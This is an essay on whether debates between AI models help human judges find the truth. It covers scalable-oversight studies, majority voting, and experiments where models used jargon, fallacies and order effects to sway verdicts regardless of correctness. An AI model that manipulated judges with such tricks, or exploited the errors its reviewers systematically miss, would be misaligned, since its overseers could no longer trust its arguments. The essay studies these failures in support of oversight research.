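Two studies from October 2026 tested model-written debates on human judges and reached different conclusions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

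This is encouraging, but about half of the gain required no ability to recognise the truth, because people who forgot their earlier beliefs and guessed would have got 50% right. The final difference of 9 points could also easily be chance, since the percentages imply groups of only around 90 and 80 people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a higher figure, 70.1%, for human judges after debates about COVID-19, though many people already had firm views on the claims it used.

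Accuracy improved further when Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of several people who had read the debates. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Of the remedies discussed here, voting most clearly addresses differences between raters, because errors that only one person makes tend to be outvoted.

A majority vote repeats any error that most of the evaluators make. If seven people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 71% of the time. On a question where each has only a 40% chance, that falls to 29%, and adding more judges lowers it further. Carro and colleagues saw something similar with language models as judges. Panels of copies of one model kept the error that most of their members started with, and expanding the panel from three to seven didn't help.

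Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested shared errors directly. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or repeated appeals to whatever the judge had heard first. Each of 369 people read one debate. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

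The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so an average debater using these tricks would probably have less effect. They also told models to use the tricks, so the experiment doesn't show that training would teach models to use them. Even so, the tricks worked when the other side had a chance to reply.

Accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this gap to speaking order, but each story used the same order in every version, so the gap could just as well come from differences between the four stories. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing.

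The same objection applies to prover-verifier games without an answer key. People then have to label which solutions are correct, and if they reliably mistake a certain kind of wrong solution for a right one, the verifier will learn to accept it. The helpful prover will also learn to produce it, since it is labeled correct.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a form of debate that allows for systematic human errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that no one knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also overwrite the human judge's answers on up to the same share of questions. In principle, if both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of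 human errors of that size.

The share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters trained to win won't ask ordinary questions. If a debate comes down to ten questions and all ten fall within that 1%, a judge who is usually right 99% of the time could get every one wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.
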